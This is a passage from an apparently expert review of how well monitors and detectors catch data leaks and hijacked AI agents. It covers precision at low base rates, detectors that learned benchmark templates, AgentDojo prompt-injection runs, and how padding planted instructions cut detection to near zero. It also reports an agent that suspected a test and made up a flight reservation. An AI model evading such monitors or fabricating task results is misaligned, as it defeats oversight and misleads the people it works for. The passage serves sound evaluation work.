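*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) uses a method whose output is easier to check. A model writes example text that should produce activity similar to the original, rather than a description of that activity. Anyone with access to the original model can run the text through it and measure the match. A good match confirms that the text produces similar activity, but someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

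In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on similar tools, which translate internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work has become more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

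*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that monitors that interpret a model's activity through language can never be completely sound. The model computes with numbers, and a translation into words may misrepresent what it is doing. Mickens recommends adding taint tracking, which still works when the agent encodes the data because it doesn't depend on understanding the model.

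## How far can the published detection rates be trusted?

Most tests of monitors contain far more leaks or attacks than an ordinary office would see. The published detection rates can still be correct, but the tests don't show how many of a monitor's alarms would be false in daily use.

### When leaks are rare

Suppose one tool call in 10,000 is a leak, and a company's monitor has the error rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's auto mode. It misses 5.7 per cent of leaks and flags 0.4 per cent of harmless calls. A million calls would contain 100 leaks. The monitor would catch about 94 of them and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real leaks, would be about 2.3 per cent, or one in 43.

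If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are leaks, $R$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies this formula to auto mode and to NeuroTaint, an auditing tool. Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, where half the scenarios are positive.

| Share of cases that are leaks | Precision at auto mode's rates | Precision at NeuroTaint's rates |
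|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% | 92.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 96.3% | 56.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 70.4% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Anthropic measured auto mode's false positive rate on its employees' real tool calls, but its miss rate on synthetic attempts to steal data. If one call in 10,000 is a leak, using the 17 per cent miss rate that Anthropic found for real overeager actions would lower precision only from 2.3 to 2.0 per cent. The false positive rate affects precision much more, and the 0.4 per cent figure is based on only about 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls. Sampling error alone could put precision anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.2 per cent.

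Auto mode's rates are also measured per call and NeuroTaint's per scenario, which is the main reason auto mode looks much better in the table. If a run has 100 checked calls and false alarms are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per call produces at least one false alarm in 33 per cent of harmless runs. NeuroTaint flagged only 8 per cent of harmless scenarios. If one call in 10,000 leaks data, about one run in 100 contains a leak, and precision per run would be about 3 per cent for auto mode and 10.6 per cent for NeuroTaint.

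A published false positive rate of zero needs similar care. When Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review NeuroTaint's alarms, the combined system blocked 179 of the 200 real flows and none of the 200 harmless cases. With so few harmless cases, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. If one case in 100 were a leak, precision at that rate would be about 38 per cent, not the published 100.

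Nobody knows how common leaks are in real offices. Agents broke a safety rule in 42 per cent of the scored runs in the Singapore–Korea evaluation, but every task there contained something to leak. If one office task in twenty resembled those, about 2 per cent of runs would break a rule. False alarms also matter more in some settings than in others. In auto mode the agent usually just tries another approach, so a precision of 2.3 per cent may be tolerable. It would be much less tolerable if an HR officer had to read every flagged email.

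### Testing detectors of hijacked agents

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agents in records of tool use. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. Six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one tested an attacker who adapted to the detector.

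They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, all generated by one model. Its harmless runs include "hard negatives", which are meant to be difficult to tell from attacks. They also used recorded runs by five models on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. Removing very short runs left 2,294 successful attacks and 392 runs without an attack.

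Most of the detectors were simple models that Abbasi and colleagues trained themselves. One used ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tool results. A second added how often the agent used each tool. A third, a small neural network, took the tool names in order as input, and a fourth counted words in the full text of the run.

They also tested Meta's AlignmentCheck, a monitor that needs no training. They gave it the user's request and the tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's reasoning, even though Meta designed it to use the reasoning. They ran it separately on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

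The table gives the results on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues set the trained detectors' thresholds to catch 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck flagged a run if it flagged any step in that run. The last column assumes that 2 per cent of runs are attacks.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
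| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word counts | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The detector with an AUC of 0.879 would still raise about 12 false alarms for every real one. In a more extreme case, MIRAGE's probe on Phi-3.5 had a perfect AUC but flagged every harmless encoding task.

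Precision also depended on which harmless runs the test included. The detector that used behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7 per cent of the hard negatives. Its precision was therefore 11.7 per cent if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 per cent if all were hard negatives.

NeuroTaint's precision depends even more on this choice, because 14 of its 16 false alarms came from harmless scenarios on the same topic as the source. If one run in 100 leaked data, its precision would be 47 per cent in an office with no harmless same-topic runs, and under 2 per cent if they made up half the harmless runs.

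### Detectors that learned the dataset

The word-counting detector did almost perfectly on AgentDrift because the generator used a different template for each kind of run, and the detector had learned the templates' wording. The word "2026", for example, appeared in 74 per cent of the ordinary harmless training runs but only 5 per cent of the attacks. AgentDojo had a similar flaw. Five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appeared in 99.6 per cent of the successful attacks and in none of the runs without an attack, so a rule that searched for them had an AUC of 0.998.

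When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's attacks were detectable. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a hijack, among other things, and the test can't show which difference caused the failure.

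AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. It checks whether an action serves the user's request, which makes sense in any dataset. But Meta had previously evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

Its alarms were less useful than its AUC suggests. With Llama, it caught 90.0 per cent of AgentDojo's attacks but also flagged 17.3 per cent of the harmless runs. If 2 per cent of runs were attacks, only 9.6 per cent of its alarms would be correct. With Claude, it caught 88.3 per cent of the attacks and flagged 3.8 per cent of the harmless runs, so 32 per cent of its alarms would be correct at the same attack rate (confidence interval 20 to 59 per cent). But with the same Claude version, it flagged nearly a third of the harmless runs in AgentDrift. All four false positive rates were above the 2.5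 per cent from Meta's private test, though Meta used a different model and included the agent's reasoning.

### New tools

Companies often connect agents to new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors on tools missing from their training data, by hiding a growing share of the tool names in AgentDrift's test runs. The tool-sequence detector had an AUC of 0.936 when every tool was familiar, the best of the three detectors that didn't read the text. Its AUC fell to 0.674, the worst of the three, when every tool was unfamiliar. The behaviour detector, which ignores tool names, stayed at 0.830 throughout. The ranking changed when roughly half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools.

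The alarm thresholds also failed. The tool-sequence detector flagged 4.5 per cent of harmless runs when every tool was in its training data and 73.7 per cent when none was. It represents any unfamiliar tool by a single "unknown" marker, but it was never trained on that marker because the training data contained no unfamiliar tools. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the marker during training largely fixed this. The false positive rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and the AUC with no familiar tools rose to 0.794.

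Some detectors also relied on features an attacker could change. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tended to have shorter tool results. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted instruction cut the detection rate from 77.1 to 3.3 per cent for the detector with tool counts, and from 68.2 per cent to zero for the tool-sequence detector. Abbasi and colleagues measured only the effect on the detectors, so they don't know whether the longer instructions would still have hijacked the agents.

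### From hijacks to leaks

These detection rates are for hijacking, so they can't be used to estimate how often leaks would be detected. A hijacked agent may make a payment or abandon its task without disclosing anything. An agent that carelessly tells Dana Reyes's contractor about her diabetes hasn't been hijacked, so AgentDrift and AgentDojo would both count its run as harmless.

Precision falls when the cases to be detected are rare, and this applies equally to leaks because it follows from arithmetic. Any trained leak detector could also learn a benchmark's templates or fail on new tools. A pattern that matches card numbers would avoid the problem with new tools if it checked every outgoing argument, whatever the tool was called.

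### A judge that already has the secrets

Language models seem much more reliable when they grade agents in a test. Baek and colleagues had people check the model judge's decisions on one run of each task for each model. The people and the judge agreed on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs (99.3 per cent) and 390 of 408 in Korea's (95.6 per cent). The three disagreements in Singapore's sample were in three different runs, so the people and the judge agreed on every criterion in 91.7 per cent of those runs.

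A judge can agree with people on most safety criteria and still miss many breaches. Across both institutes' results, agents met about 88 per cent of the safety criteria that applied, so a judge that marked every one as met would be right most of the time. The real judge did much better than that, but Baek and colleagues don't report how many of the safety breaches identified by people it also detected.

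The judge also had information that an office monitor seldom has. In one task, the agent had to send a partner company a meeting summary without revealing that its own company might sue. The judge's criteria quoted the confidential passage and gave the email addresses of the two people who must not receive it. In another task, the agent passed a customer's request to two outside partners, and the criteria listed the details each partner was not allowed to have.

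Baek and colleagues deliberately wrote narrow criteria, asking, for instance, whether any email disclosed an API key instead of whether any email disclosed sensitive information. Narrow criteria are good for grading a test because they leave less to interpretation. But a deployed monitor usually has to answer a question like "Did the agent tell anyone something they shouldn't know?", which is much harder than "Did the email to the contractor mention diabetes?" The judge that Guo and colleagues used to find leaks in newer agents had similar help. A company can give its monitor some of this advantage by registering sensitive records and their permitted recipients beforehand, as FlowSeal requires.

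### Criteria that never applied

When an agent didn't reach the step that a safety criterion covered, Baek and colleagues marked the criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. This can make an agent that does less look safer.

Model A's results on Singapore's six tasks are an example. The table counts the same 290 safety criteria in each institute's runs.

| Run by | Met | Broken | Not applicable | Share met, of those that applied |
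|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 242 | 42 | 6 | 85.2% |
| Korea | 222 | 31 | 37 | 87.7% |

The published table gives Singapore's score as 80.0 per cent, but the counts in the same table give 85.2 per cent. Model A scored higher in Korea's runs, although it met 20 fewer criteria there. Its score in Korea's runs would have been 77 per cent if it had failed all 37 untested criteria, and 89 per cent if it had met them all. The results therefore don't show whether the agent was more careful in Singapore's runs or Korea's.

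Baek and colleagues publish the share of criteria that didn't apply, so readers can make this check. Readers need the same information from studies of monitors. On TaintBench, attacks that the agent refused counted as misses, which made the monitor look worse even though those cases didn't test it.

### The same tasks on different software

The two institutes' test software differed. Singapore's passed the conversation back and forth between the agent and a simulated user, while Korea's required the agent to call the user as a tool. They also had different limits on the length of a run, and some of the tools differed.

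On Korea's six tasks, these differences changed which model was the most accurate.

| Correctness criteria met | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by Singapore | 86.4% | 93.5% | 89.7% |
| Run by Korea | 90.2% | 84.5% | 74.2% |

Model A came last in Singapore's runs and first in Korea's, partly because Singapore excluded 17 runs that reached the step limit. If Singapore had counted every criterion in those runs as failed, the three models would have scored 81, 87 and 79 per cent, and Model B would still have come first. The finding about safety was more stable, since Model B had the best safety score on these tasks in both sets of runs.

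The simulated user also introduced errors. In one flight-booking run, the agent said it couldn't find the reservation, and the simulated user invented a confirmation number and flight times. In another, the booking site wouldn't open, and the agent concluded it was in a test and made up a reservation. If agents behave differently when they suspect a test, the leaks in a benchmark may not resemble those that occur in deployment.

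Two research groups comparing monitors on different software could easily find ten-point gaps that the monitors did not cause. Independent replication would help, but outsiders can rarely replicate tests of the monitoring that AI companies run on their own models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test any monitor themselves. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

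### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would use real traffic from the kind of work the monitor will check. Anthropic did this when it measured auto mode's false positives on programmers' commands, but that rate may not hold for an HR department's harmless emails, which look very different. Reviewers would have to search the traffic for unnoticed leaks, because otherwise the test would count some correct alarms as false. They would also be reading private records, so the company would need to limit who does this work.

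Real leaks may be too rare to collect in large numbers, but evaluators could plant some in copies of the same runs. One copy of the handover note might give the contractor only Reyes's leave date, while another adds her diagnosis. A third could include the diagnosis but go to the first-aid officer, who is allowed to have it. Because the rest of the run stays the same, a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a template. The evaluators would measure the detection rate on the planted leaks and the false positive rate on the harmless runs, then calculate precision at several realistic leak rates.

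Each planted leak should carry a label for its form, such as copy, paraphrase, summary, inference or encoding. A single average detection rate could hide that a monitor catches every copied card number but misses every inference. About 140 leaks of each form would be enough to measure a detection rate near 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points.

The test should also include tools that the developers didn't use to train the monitor or set its threshold. Abbasi and colleagues recommend publishing the share of test calls that use tools the developers had already used, and adding a simple word-counting detector for comparison. If this detector does nearly as well as the monitor, the benchmark is probably too easy.

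Finally, evaluators should set a limit on false alarms in advance. If a company's agents make 100,000 checked calls a day and its staff can handle 20 false alarms a day, the false positive rate can't exceed 0.02 per cent, a twentieth of auto mode's. Evaluators would use earlier traffic to choose a threshold that meets this limit, then report the share of leaks the monitor catches at that threshold. They would need many harmless calls, because even a monitor with no false alarms in 15,000 calls could have a true false positive rate of 0.02 per cent. If one call in 10,000 leaked data and the monitor caught half of the leaks, five of the 25 alarms each day would be real.
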